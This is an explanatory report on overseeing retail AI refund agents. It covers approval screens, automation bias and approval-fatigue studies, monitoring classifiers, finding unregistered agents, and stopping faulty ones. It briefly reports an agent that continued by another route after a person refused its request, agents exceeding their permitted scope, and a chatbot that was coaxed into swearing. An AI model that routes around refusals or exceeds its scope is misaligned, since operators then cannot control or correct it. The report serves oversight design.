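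A refusal needs to stop more than one tool call. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Carol's refusal should therefore block every further refund on that order until a person lifts the block. A member of staff should also explain the decision to the customer, because a reviewer they never meet doesn't give them a human to speak to. In a survey of more than 1,000 UK consumers by the delivery software company Scurri, 88% said they should always have the option of speaking to a human, according to Retail Times' *Fifty eight per cent of retailers are ready to give AI control* (2026).

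An approval should cover exactly what Carol read. The software can calculate a fingerprint of the tool, order, amount and card, and release the payment only if the final call has the same fingerprint. If the agent changes £180 to £210, the case goes back to her. The approval should also expire after an hour and work only once. Just before payment, the software runs the policy check again, in case another refund on the same order went through while she was deciding.

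The reviewer's screen should have no button for approving all similar cases, because tired reviewers are likely to use it to avoid repeated questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes data on users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, 62% of whom had either run it in a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for the commands it runs on their computers.

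### What review costs and when it pays

Lowering the threshold for human review can require a much larger team. Suppose 4% of the refund agent's 10,000 daily requests exceed £100. At three minutes each, reviewing those 400 requests takes 20 hours, which requires two and a half people on eight-hour shifts. If 25% of requests exceed £50, lowering the threshold to that amount increases the workload to 2,500 reviews and 125 hours, which requires nearly 16 people.

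Averages understate the problem because complaints don't arrive evenly. In an hour with 1,000 requests, the £100 threshold produces 40 referrals and needs two reviewers. The £50 threshold produces 250 referrals and needs 12 or 13 reviewers, or customers wait.

On money alone, a review is worth doing when

p × L × d > c

where p is the share of proposed actions that are wrong, L is the average loss from a wrong one, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and c is the cost of a review. With p at 2%, L at £150 and c at £1.50 (three minutes at £30 an hour), a reviewer who catches 60% of errors saves £1.80 per review, so the review pays. One who catches 40% saves £1.20, and it doesn't. The break-even point is 50%.

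The same rule is a strong argument against the £50 threshold, which would add 2,100 refunds a day of between £50 and £100, averaging perhaps £75. If 2% are wrong, a reviewer who caught every error would save an average of £1.50 per refund, which is what the review costs. A reviewer who caught 60% of errors would save 90p, so the retailer would lose 60p per review, or £1,260 a day.

Reviewers also refuse some refunds they should approve. If f is the share of correct proposals they refuse and H is the cost of each wrongful refusal, the rule becomes

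p × L × d > c + (1 − p) × f × H

Suppose Carol wrongly refuses 2% of correct refunds, and each mistake costs £20 in complaints and lost custom. These mistakes add an average of 39p to the cost of each review, which is more than the 30p gain in the first example.

The retailer can estimate p from a random sample of past cases, but d is harder to estimate because errors that reviewers miss leave no obvious trace. The formula also can't put a sensible price on an injury or a false accusation. Actions that risk either one need sign-off even where sign-off loses money, which makes the reviewer's competence more important.

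### Whether reviewers catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of this bias in several kinds of AI-assisted work, including medical diagnosis, but the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

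*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 2,784 online workers checked suggestions they believed came from an AI. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a proposed figure for greenhouse gas emissions, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew every right answer.

The workers caught 82% of typing errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of errors when they had to understand the task's written rules to spot them. In the refund example, a reviewer who caught 82% of errors would save £2.46 per review, and one who caught 31% would save 93p, well below the £1.50 cost.

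Half of the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These workers accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A small bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. Workers who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors.

The difference between kinds of error probably carries over to retail better than the percentages do. A wrong order number is like a wrong cell, and a misread warranty exclusion is like an error about the emissions rules. A trained returns team should know its own policy better than the online workers knew rules that were new to them. But four of the seven suggestions Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, while Carol would see only one wrong refund in fifty, so she would find it harder to stay alert.

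Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands when an agent asks for permission. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were taking part in a study, but not what it measured. They caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

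At a catch rate of 13.6%, a refund review would save 41p. That rate is probably too low for a returns team, because reviewing refunds is their job, while the testers had to interrupt other work and had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing most of these approval requests with automated checks. However, the command in the study was plainly dangerous, and many bad refunds would be much harder to spot.

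Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests (an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%). A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if 98% of proposed refunds are correct, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them. The planted commands are much better evidence of carelessness, because approving them was always wrong.

The decline within a session fits what researchers call approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to them. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar decline over months. They followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest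 and latest reviews.

The proposed changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code fell during the same period, which makes general leniency an unlikely explanation. But Yu and colleagues could not measure the quality of the agents' code, and if it improved, some of the extra approvals were justified. A retailer would face the same doubt if its own approval rate rose after a model update.

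Reviewers may not notice when their attention slips. In interviews with 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants could describe overseeing AI less closely, but did not necessarily recognise it at the time. Carol's manager would therefore learn little by asking her whether she reads each case carefully.

Some results are more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made their own identification before seeing the AI's advice, then switched to a wrong recommendation at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. This covers only one form of over-reliance on AI, but it suggests that people who have already made a judgment don't simply defer to the AI.

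### Ben Green's critique

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that human oversight can do harm even when everyone means well. Of the 41 laws, policies and guidance documents he surveyed, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green's first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do override algorithmic advice, but often to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing. Explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Green adds that companies and governments adopt an algorithm because it outperforms people at a task,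 then ask people to find its mistakes, which can be harder than doing the task themselves.

Green's second objection is that having a human reviewer makes a bad system look safe and shifts blame away from it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that if an algorithm needs constant correction, its owner should improve it or stop using it.

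Not all of this applies to shops. Judges and police officers were often assessing predictions or uncertain matches, while Carol can check whether the customer paid £180 and whether the warehouse has the mixer, which should make her job easier. Accusing someone of fraud is much closer to Green's cases, because it depends on a guess about their intentions.

His point about blame applies to retailers almost unchanged. If a retailer launches an agent with a 20% error rate and tells Carol to catch the mistakes, that decision is the main error, and the retailer has made it before she opens the first case.

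Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. A retailer has no equivalent of public approval, but it can adopt the rest by requiring the owner to show, before launch, that the agent is good enough for the task and that reviewers catch a known share of its errors.

### Fewer and better-chosen referrals

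If Carol handles 20 cases an hour, she reaches her fiftieth after two and a half hours. Anthropic's results suggest this could matter, so a retailer might limit how long anyone reviews without a break or a change of task. But the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on, so reducing the number of cases can't be the whole remedy.

Choosing cases better has more effect on the sums. If p is 2%, eight of 400 daily refunds above £100 are wrong. Suppose 100 of the 400 have a warning sign, such as a recent change of address, and these include six of the eight errors. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, reviewing one of these 100 refunds is worth £5.40, while reviewing one of the other 300 is worth only 60p. The retailer could let those 300 through under its hourly cap and read a random sample afterwards.

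A second language model could help to pick the cases that need human sign-off. In a test by Anthropic, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Human testers caught only six that the check had missed, so together they would have stopped 89.6%. But in an earlier evaluation, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic warned that the check was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. A retailer would have to test such a model on its own refunds.

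### Planted test cases

The most direct way to measure d is to give reviewers some cases with known errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* calls this habituation testing. The software blocks each test action from taking effect, even if the reviewer approves it. The paper also suggests recording how often reviewers edit or reject proposals and how quickly they approve them.

The retailer needs a fairly large number of tests. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the observed rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%, a range that includes the 50% break-even point. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. At eight planted cases a day among 400 real ones, the team would reach 200 in 25 days.

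Planted errors also change the performance they are meant to measure. Eight of them would double the number of errors reviewers see each day, which may make reviewers more alert than usual. The planted errors should resemble real mistakes, including misread policies and wrongful refusals. The tests should also include correct refunds that look odd, because a team that learns to refuse anything unusual would score well on the errors alone.

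Time to approval is harder to interpret. In the study by Yu and colleagues, comments became less common while the median delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because work sat in a queue for longer. A retailer should measure how long Carol has a case open rather than how long the customer waits.

IMDA advises regular audits of whether human oversight remains effective. Planted cases give such an audit something to count.

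### Independent evidence on the screen

Hossain and colleagues tested their approval screen on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people using each of four designs. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's rules:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
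| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's rules and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, linked, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The gain from linking them was smaller, and after statistical adjustment the true effect could be zero. When the problem ran through several earlier steps, people wrongly approved seven of 30 requests with each design. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people likewise missed small but important errors in a long display of an agent's steps, so sending Carol the whole audit trail would be a poor substitute for a well-designed screen.

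Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were harmful, which affects how its results apply to a shop. If a shop had 400 referrals a day, eight of them errors, then at the rates in the table, moving from the barest screen to the fullest would catch two or three more errors a day but also lead reviewers to refuse about 23 more honest customers. Real refund reviewers would probably behave differently, but the imbalance is a good reason for "refuse" to mean that a person asks the customer another question rather than denying the refund.

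The facts on the screen should come from the warehouse, the payment system or the customer, because the agent's summary will repeat any mistakes the agent made. People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, according to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). So for a fraud accusation, the screen could hide the agent's conclusion until Carol has recorded hers. Green considers this approach promising, although it takes longer and would be excessive for a £110 kettle.

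### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%. On the £150 refund, a second review costs another £1.50 but adds only 72p of value, so it isn't worth the cost. A second review probably is worth the cost for a price change like the one that mispriced the kettle. If 1% of such changes are wrong and each error loses £10,800, catching another 24% of errors saves about £26 per change on average.

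Their mistakes will usually be related, however. If both reviewers misunderstand the warranty, they will approve the same bad refund. A second reviewer also adds little if she can see that Carol has already approved the case, so the screen should hide Carol's answer until the second reviewer has given hers. For a recall message, it makes sense to choose people with different knowledge, such as someone from product safety to check the hazard and someone from customer service to check the wording.

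### Time and authority to refuse

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, reviews earlier research and reports mixed evidence on whether time pressure worsens automation bias. Even so, a retailer can't expect Carol to open the photographs, the order and the delivery record in 20 seconds. It should base her workload on how long careful reviews take, and let the queue grow or bring in more staff at busy times.

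Refusing should also take no more effort than approving. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a written explanation, the retailer adds the same kind of extra work that made participants in Beck and colleagues' study accept more errors. Carol could choose a short reason whether she approves or refuses, and a colleague could follow up with the customer.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust. In a returns team, that pressure might come from a target for cases closed per hour. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals, which would help reveal the effect of such a target. Managers should respond to a long run by reading the cases, since the customers may all have been honest.

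Carol also needs to be able to refuse a refund that the returns manager wants to approve. The manager may overrule her, but should do so under the manager's own login, so that the log doesn't show Carol approving a payment she refused.

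## Finding unregistered agents, re-testing changed ones and stopping faulty ones

Carol Dent can review refunds only from an agent that the retailer has connected to its policy check. If a marketing manager has built her own agent to email vouchers to unhappy customers, no reviewer will see what it proposes. To know whether staff follow its rules, a retailer has to search for agents missing from the register. It also has to retest registered agents when they change, and stop faulty ones before they affect many customers.

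### How agents get ahead of approval

An employee can now build an agent inside software the company already uses, such as its project tracker, customer database or chat tool, as an executive at the security company Nudge Security points out in Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026). The employee doesn't have to buy anything or ask an engineer, so nothing prompts a review.

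A committee that reviews proposed agents can easily fall behind. Suppose a retailer has 2,000 office staff and 1% of them propose an agent each month. If the committee meets for two hours a month and spends half an hour on each proposal, it can decide four of the 20, so the backlog grows by 16 a month. Staff with deadlines might not wait for approval. Delinea (2026), which sells identity software, surveyed 2,250 employees outside IT, and 76% said they had at some point bypassed the approval process for using AI.

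Suppliers add agents too. A helpdesk software supplier might include one in a routine update, years after anyone reviewed the contract. The retailer can ask for a clause that requires the supplier to give notice of new agent features and keep them off until the retailer turns them on.

The retailer could shorten the queue by letting staff register low-risk agents themselves. An agent that only summarises its creator's documents might need just a one-page form. The committee could then spend its time on agents that make payments, change prices or write to customers.

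### Comparing the register with other records

Scans of code, running software and credentials each produce a different list of agents. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that the differences between these lists are the most useful result. An agent that exists in the code but never runs does no harm, but running software that has credentials and appears in no known code needs urgent attention. They have written software to compare the lists but have not yet added it to their live system.

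A retailer can start with records it already has:

| Compare the register with | What this can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keys, service accounts and access that staff have granted to apps | An agent with its own login but no register entry | An agent hidden behind an employee's ordinary login |
| Network traffic | Software on company machines that contacts a model supplier | An agent that runs inside a cloud service |
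| Administrators' pages in business software | Agents that staff built there | Software the IT department doesn't know about |
| Supplier contracts, invoices and expense claims | Agents that the retailer pays for | Free features and trials |

The usual security tools miss many agents built by staff. Nudge Security found that these agents often run on their creator's login, so the company's identity system has no new account to manage and the logs show only the employee. They also run outside company devices, and their data can pass between cloud services without crossing the company's network.

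In Nudge Security's data, the median organisation with at least one agent had seven, and about 44% of these organisations had more than ten. The agents ran on 15 platforms, so searching one administrator's page would miss many of them. Nudge Security sells tools for finding agents and counted only those its tools detected, so these figures may not represent retailers in general.

A policy check can also help operators see what agents are trying to do. Oswal and Cadeddu's system records the undefined actions it refuses. If the refund agent tries to change a supplier's bank details, someone has probably given it a new tool. The system keeps one row for each type of action, so that a refused agent retrying thousands of times doesn't fill the table. This method can't find the marketing manager's voucher agent, which never contacts the policy check.

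Once the retailer finds the voucher agent, it should pause new vouchers and find out which customers are already expecting one. It can then give the agent an owner, a mandate and its own login, or retire it. Punishing the manager would probably encourage her colleagues to hide their own agents.

Retiring the agent includes revoking its access. Help Net Security describes a 2025 breach in which attackers stole access tokens that companies had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' customer databases. Such access lasts until someone revokes it, even if the employee who granted it stopped using the tool long ago.

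The retailer can also estimate how many agents it hasn't found, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a search of credentials finds 40 agents and a search of business software finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The credentials search found two thirds of the agents on the software list. If it also found two thirds of all agents, there are about 60, ten more than the 50 the retailer has found. The true number is likely to be higher, because the two searches often miss the same agents.

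### What Netskope measured in retail

The main retail data come from Netskope, a security company that inspects traffic between businesses and cloud services. It published its retail report on 22 September 2026 (Geller, 2026, *Retailers tamp down shadow AI but struggle to oversee agentic sprawl*). According to *Retail AI leaks sensitive data to unauthorised users* (Lagonsin, 2026), Netskope drew on 15 months of combined usage data from some of its retail customers.

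The clearest sign of growth is in the use of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI systems to outside tools and data. The number of agents using remote MCP servers rose by about 400%, and activity on these connections rose by about 300%. Neither press account gives a starting number, so the increase could be from a handful of agents or from thousands. It is also unclear whether the 400% refers to agents or users. Netskope's cross-industry report counts users who reach these servers, according to Express Computer's *Downstream AI data violations more than double*, and one user may run several agents.

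Retailers brought more of their employees' AI use under company control. Use of company-managed AI accounts rose from 40% to 73%, while use of personal accounts fell from 70% to 44%. The share of people switching between the two rose from 11% to 18%. If these are shares of the same group of AI users, the share who used only personal accounts fell from 59% to 26%. An agent in a personal account is particularly hard to find because the retailer has no administrator's page to search.

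Professional Security's *AI round-up* reports that about 85% of the AI-related violations in Netskope's security alerts involved data that people sent into AI tools. In another 9.5%, an AI system returned protected data to someone who should not have had it. These shares of alerts depend on what each retailer set the software to look for, so they don't measure how often an agent gives a customer someone else's address.

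Netskope sells AI traffic inspection and argues in its cross-industry report that companies need it (Netskope, 2026), so it has a commercial interest in the findings. Its retail data are good evidence that more agents are reaching outside tools, but they don't separate registered agents from unregistered ones.

In LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI*, 56% of 400 British and American security decision-makers said autonomous agents fell outside their organisation's existing controls. The security company BlackFog paid for the survey. The answers don't show whether those agents were unregistered, because a registered agent can also fall outside a company's controls.

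### Changes that should reopen approval

Professional Security, citing the World Economic Forum, reports that 64% of companies assess an AI tool's security before deploying it, up from 37% a year earlier. But an agent depends on a model, tools and other software, any of which may change after approval. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that the usual controls would correctly identify, authorise and record an agent even if someone had replaced one of its components with a compromised version the day before.

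For the refund agent, at least five kinds of change should reopen approval:

- **New model version.** The new model may accept vaguer claims of damage or ask fewer questions before it proposes a refund.
- **New tool.** A tool for changing delivery addresses would help a thief who has a customer's password.
- **New data.** If the agent starts to read suppliers' warranty documents, it also takes in text that outsiders wrote.
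- **Changed prompt.** An instruction to sound more helpful may lead the agent to promise refunds it can't approve.
- **New market.** German buyers of faulty goods generally have to accept a repair or replacement before a refund, so an agent that applied UK rules would give them wrong answers.

The depth of the review can depend on the change. A corrected spelling mistake in the prompt might need only an automated test, while a new tool should send the mandate back to the owner. Software can calculate a fingerprint of the prompt, tool list and components, and pause the agent if the fingerprint no longer matches the register. This check would miss a supplier's unannounced change to the model, or a new market if the website began accepting orders from Germany.

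### A regression test built from past cases

A regression test reruns old cases to find out whether a change has broken something that used to work. For the refund agent, the retailer could build one like this:

1. The returns team chooses 300 cases from the audit trail. They include ordinary claims, amounts just above and below £100, justified refusals, prompt injections and every past incident.
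2. An experienced colleague decides the right outcome for each case, because the original decision may have been wrong.
3. Engineers replace the customers' personal details and load the orders into a copy of the shop's systems that can't pay anyone.
4. Software runs the old and new versions five times on each case and compares the results with the right outcomes.

If the new version asks a question that the old one didn't, the saved conversation won't contain an answer. A second language model can then play the customer, as in τ-bench, using the facts of the original complaint.

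An average score can hide a serious change. The old and new versions might each fail 30 of the 1,500 runs, the old one by asking unnecessary questions and the new one by turning away customers with faulty goods. The retailer should therefore mark some cases as essential and block the release if the agent fails any of them even once.

Engineers who can see the cases tend to adjust the prompt until the agent passes, so the returns team should keep some cases hidden and add new ones regularly. Even if the agent passes all 300 cases, it could plausibly still fail on 1% of similar requests, or 100 a day.

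### A limited release

A limited release can find faults that the old cases missed. At first, the new version can run beside the old one and propose refunds that the payment system does not process. The retailer can then give the new version 1% of real requests, chosen at random, and have staff read all 100 cases a day, which takes a little over three hours at two minutes each.

If a fault affects one request in 200, staff have a 39% chance of seeing it on the first day and a 97% chance within a week, assuming they recognise it. If the week goes well, the new version can handle 10% of requests and then all of them. The retailer should keep the old version ready throughout so it can switch back within minutes.

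### When a supplier changes the model without notice

The best protection is to choose a dated version of the model that the supplier has agreed not to alter. Suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, so the contract should also require notice and a period in which the old and new versions are both available. A small retailer may not have the bargaining power to get these terms from a large AI company.

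The retailer can still watch for changes that the supplier hasn't announced. Each morning, software could run 50 old cases four times each. If about four of these 200 runs normally fail but 12 fail one day, something has probably changed. The retailer should then run the full regression test and ask the supplier what happened.

It also has to decide how to handle refunds in the meantime. Lowering the sign-off threshold to £50 would reduce the risk but require nearly 16 reviewers. Most retailers would find it more practical to switch to a second model they had already tested, or to go back to their old returns software for a day.

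### Pausing, revoking and shutting down

An owner who finds a fault can stop one type of action, all of the agent's access or the agent itself.

Pausing an action type is the mildest choice. If an agent gets refund amounts wrong, for example, the policy check can refuse every "issue refund" call while the agent continues to look up orders and tell customers that a colleague will handle their claims. Someone also has to change what the agent tells customers, or it may keep promising refunds it can't issue.

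Revoking an agent's credentials cuts it off from every system it reaches with them. This is the right response if an intruder may have taken over the agent or copied its keys. It is harder to do when the agent shares an employee's login, because the retailer may have to lock the employee out too.

Shutting the agent down ends its conversations as well, so it suits an agent that is telling people something dangerous or behaving in a way nobody understands. The retailer should revoke the agent's credentials first, because some software automatically restarts a program that has stopped. The retailer also has to stop any helpers the agent started and cancel its scheduled tasks.

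A stop should take effect immediately. Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks an off switch before every action, so a stopped agent loses its authority at the next step, even if its credentials are valid for several more minutes. They point out that operators hesitate to use a slow switch. A retailer could practise stopping the refund agent during a quiet hour every few months and time how long its owner takes.

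### What happens to half-finished orders

Suppose a customer is exchanging a pair of boots for a larger size. The agent has reserved the new pair and booked a courier to collect the old one, but the retailer stops the agent before it orders delivery of the new pair. The courier will still collect the old boots, leaving the customer with none.

The retailer therefore needs a list of every case the agent opened but didn't finish. For each one, staff check which steps took effect, then either complete the exchange or reverse those steps. Here they should normally complete it, because the customer has an agreement and has done nothing wrong.

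If the agent sent a refund request just before it was stopped and received no answer, the refund may or may not have gone through. Staff should look up the refund's reference number in the payment system before trying again. A well-designed payment system also blocks a second payment with the same reference.

### Shortening a six-hour fault

The refund agent averages about 417 requests an hour, so a fault that nobody notices for six hours affects about 2,500 requests. Suppose an update makes the agent refund every item in an order when only one is faulty. The average refund rises from £40 to £80. Each refund matches what the customer paid and is below £100, so it passes the policy check.

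The caps on running totals don't help either. The agent now pays about £33,000 an hour, which is below the £50,000 hourly cap because the owner set that cap for the busiest hour. After six hours it has paid £200,000, well below the daily cap of £500,000.

A cap based on the normal refund total for each hour works better. If refunds in a given hour average about £17,000, the owner could set that hour's cap at £25,000. Software could also raise an alert when the average of the last 50 refunds passes £55. If single refunds typically vary by about £25 from the average, the average of 50 varies by only about £3.50, so this alert should rarely go off by chance.

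| How the fault ends | Requests affected | Overpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices after six hours | 2,500 | £100,000 |
| The agent reaches a £25,000 hourly cap | About 313 | About £12,500 |
| The alert goes off and a person pauses refunds 15 minutes later | About 123 | About £4,900 |
| The alert pauses refunds automatically | About 19 | About £760 |

The automatic pause looks like much the best option, but a false alarm would delay refunds to honest customers. For example, a delivery of broken sofas could raise the average refund for a good reason. The owner might accept a few such delays and make sure that someone can restart refunds quickly, day or night.

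Wrongful refusals reduce payments, so the retailer needs a separate alert for an unusual rise in refusals.

Many companies take much longer than six hours. In a Delinea survey of 2,254 IT and security leaders, 55% said their organisation took a full day or longer to notice that an agent had gone beyond its permitted scope. A day's delay would expose 10,000 requests to the refund agent's fault.

### Finding and repairing the affected customers

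A retailer should use the audit trail to list every decision the faulty version made, from its release until it was stopped. It shouldn't wait for complaints, because many people who are wrongly refused give up without complaining.

Suppose the update made the agent count the 30-day returns period from the order date instead of the delivery date. If the agent refused 200 of the 2,500 requests, software can recalculate the deadline for those 200 and might find that 120 were made in time. A fault in judging photographs would take longer to repair, because a person would have to look at each photograph again.

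The retailer should write to those 120 people, admit the mistake and reopen their returns without making them apply again. Some customers will have paid for a repair or given the item away after the refusal, and staff should settle those cases individually. If the agent marked anyone as a suspected fraudster, the retailer also has to correct that record in every system that copied it.

The retailer may be entitled to ask customers who received too much to return the extra £40, but the staff time and lost goodwill could outweigh the money recovered. If the fault exposed personal data, UK law generally requires the retailer to tell the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours of discovering the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

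The team should then add the case to the regression test, so that a later update can't bring back the same fault unnoticed.

### Who checks the checker

Internal auditors can see the most. They can choose 50 refunds above £100 at random and trace each one to an approval, or ask an owner to stop her agent and time how long it takes. They could also have a colleague build a harmless unregistered agent and measure how long the security team takes to find it. Any agents the retailer uses to monitor other agents need checking too. Oswal and Cadeddu apply the same policy checks and off switch to their own system's agents as to their customers' agents. But internal auditors work for the company, and they shouldn't audit controls they helped design.

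To certify a company to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, an outside body checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks, monitored its AI and corrected problems. A certificate doesn't mean that the company's refund agent pays the right amounts, and its stated scope may leave that agent out. Shoppers and suppliers should therefore read the scope before relying on the certificate.

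Retail seems to be behind other sectors in aligning with the standard. In BSI's *Trust in AI* (2025), a survey of business leaders in eight countries, 14% of those in retail said their organisation was taking steps to do so, compared with an average of 26%. BSI sells certification, and the figures are from August 2025, so they may be out of date.

A retailer can also hire outside auditors to test one of its public claims against its records. Their verdict depends on having all of those records, so Oswal and Cadeddu want each exported set to be labelled with the period it covers and treated as incomplete unless the software can show that it is complete. The retailer pays these auditors and usually decides what they examine.

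The Competition and Markets Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office don't need a retailer's permission to demand information, but they have the staff to investigate only a few companies. LBC reports that UK ministers are considering rules that could require some organisations to monitor their agents, tell others affected by an incident and preserve the evidence. The plans still need consultation and Parliament's approval, and may not cover retailers.

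Other outsiders can test very little. Suppose a journalist wants to check the claim that a person approves every refund above £100. She buys and returns 50 items at £140 each, which ties up £7,000. If 1% of such refunds skip approval, she has about a 39% chance of receiving at least one unapproved refund. Even then, she wouldn't recognise it, because a refund looks the same to the customer whether or not someone approved it.

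She can test what customers see, such as whether the agent admits to being software, describes their rights correctly and offers to put them through to a person. For the rest, she needs the retailer to publish audited figures, such as how many unregistered agents it found and how long it took to stop a faulty one. Few people seem to be asking for such information. Only 25% of the retail leaders in BSI's survey said that anyone had asked them in the past year to disclose their use of AI to customers or suppliers.

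## What happened when AI agents served customers or ran shops

Retailers publish little about their own controls, so most of the detailed cases come from companies with a reason to publicise them. Woolworths presented its agent at events held by Google, which supplies the software. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI systems behave, ran shops as experiments, partly to see what would go wrong. A year of well-handled refunds rarely makes the news, and retailers may keep quiet about failures. The cases are therefore too selective to estimate how often agents fail, but detailed enough to work out why some failures happened and what would have prevented them.

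### Woolworths' move from chatbot to agent

The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths launched its assistant, Olive, in November 2018, according to iTnews' *Woolworths to incorporate agentic AI into its Olive chatbot*. For years Olive followed fixed conversation flows, including one for refunds. It handled over 70% of the contact centre's interactions but failed on some of the more complicated ones, two Woolworths managers explained in iTnews' *Woolworths to remake its 'Everyday' chatbot into an agentic loyalty assistant*.

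In January 2026 Woolworths announced that it would rebuild Olive with Google's Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience, a set of ready-made agents for retailers. The company gave the new version to its 200,000 staff in April and scheduled the customer launch for July.

iTnews' *Woolworths gives agentic-powered Olive chatbot to its 200,000 staff* describes a demonstration in which a technology director asked for eggs, bread and a couple of other things for dinner. Olive put free-range eggs, white bread and a beef and vegetable soup in his basket, and offered some other brands. He then asked it to swap in organic products and cheaper ones. The old Olive could have done this only if a programmer had written a rule for choosing dinner.

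Google's software can also complete a purchase if the customer consents. Woolworths did not give its assistant, Olive, that ability, and Woolworths Group (2026) promised that customers would review and approve every item before checkout. If Olive misreads a recipe, the shopper can delete the wrong ingredient before paying.

Her approval protects her choice of products less, because she can remove the soup but may never see the cheaper soups that Olive left out. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, argued in the University of Sydney's *Do Woolworths shoppers want Google AI adding items to buy?* (2026) that the agent may already have shaped many of the decisions by checkout, and that its priorities reflect the retailer's pricing, promotions and commercial relationships rather than an objective view of what is best for the shopper.

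Approval at checkout doesn't cover refunds either. Woolworths also uses the new software to answer complaints and run processes such as refunds. It hopes the agent will finish more than 80% of half a million monthly conversations, or over 400,000, without passing them to staff. This share is called the "containment rate".

Containment is a risky target for a refund agent because a customer who gives up after a wrongful refusal can count as contained. The Woolworths managers gave no refund limit in their talk, and the company mentions "guardrails" in its public statements but doesn't describe an owner or an audit trail. Of the four rules, outsiders can therefore see only part of the mandate and sign-off by the customer rather than an employee.

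### The odd replies and the wrong prices

In February 2026, while customers were still using the old Olive, some reported that it had started talking about its mother. One said Olive had described its mother's "angry voice" (Lee, 2026).

In University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), Gal relays the company's comments to the Australian Financial Review, which suggest that the replies came from scripts several years old. When a customer typed something that looked like a date of birth, an old decision tree probably returned a matching "fun fact". Most of the coverage instead treated the replies as an AI behaving strangely. Woolworths removed the scripts after customers complained.

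Woolworths could do this without switching Olive off. In January 2024, a customer persuaded the delivery company DPD's chatbot to swear and to write a poem criticising the company. This problem was harder to fix because no single script was to blame, and DPD disabled the chatbot.

More seriously, OverSixty reported checks in which Olive sometimes gave prices for everyday groceries that didn't match the Woolworths website. A customer could get one answer from the chatbot and another from the company's website, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Australia's consumer regulator was already taking Woolworths to court over allegedly misleading discounts. Woolworths warned that Olive "may make mistakes" and told shoppers to check the product label, which doesn't normally show a price.

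Woolworths said it was looking into the errors. Gal suggests the language model produced prices from patterns in its training data because its link to the live price database was weak. That is plausible, but Woolworths' managers describe the old Olive as a mostly fixed system, so an out-of-date price list could also have been the cause. They say the new Olive retrieves current prices and stock levels from the company's systems, which should help in either case.

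### Olive's eight judges

Woolworths has also built eight automated "judges" to check Olive's answers, and has publicly described three of them. The "number cruncher" recalculates prices, unit prices and serving sizes. The "product detective" compares product descriptions with the official ones and with legal and food-safety requirements. The "goal judge" checks whether Olive did what the customer asked, so Olive fails if a customer asks for a roast chicken dinner for $20 and the basket comes to $25.

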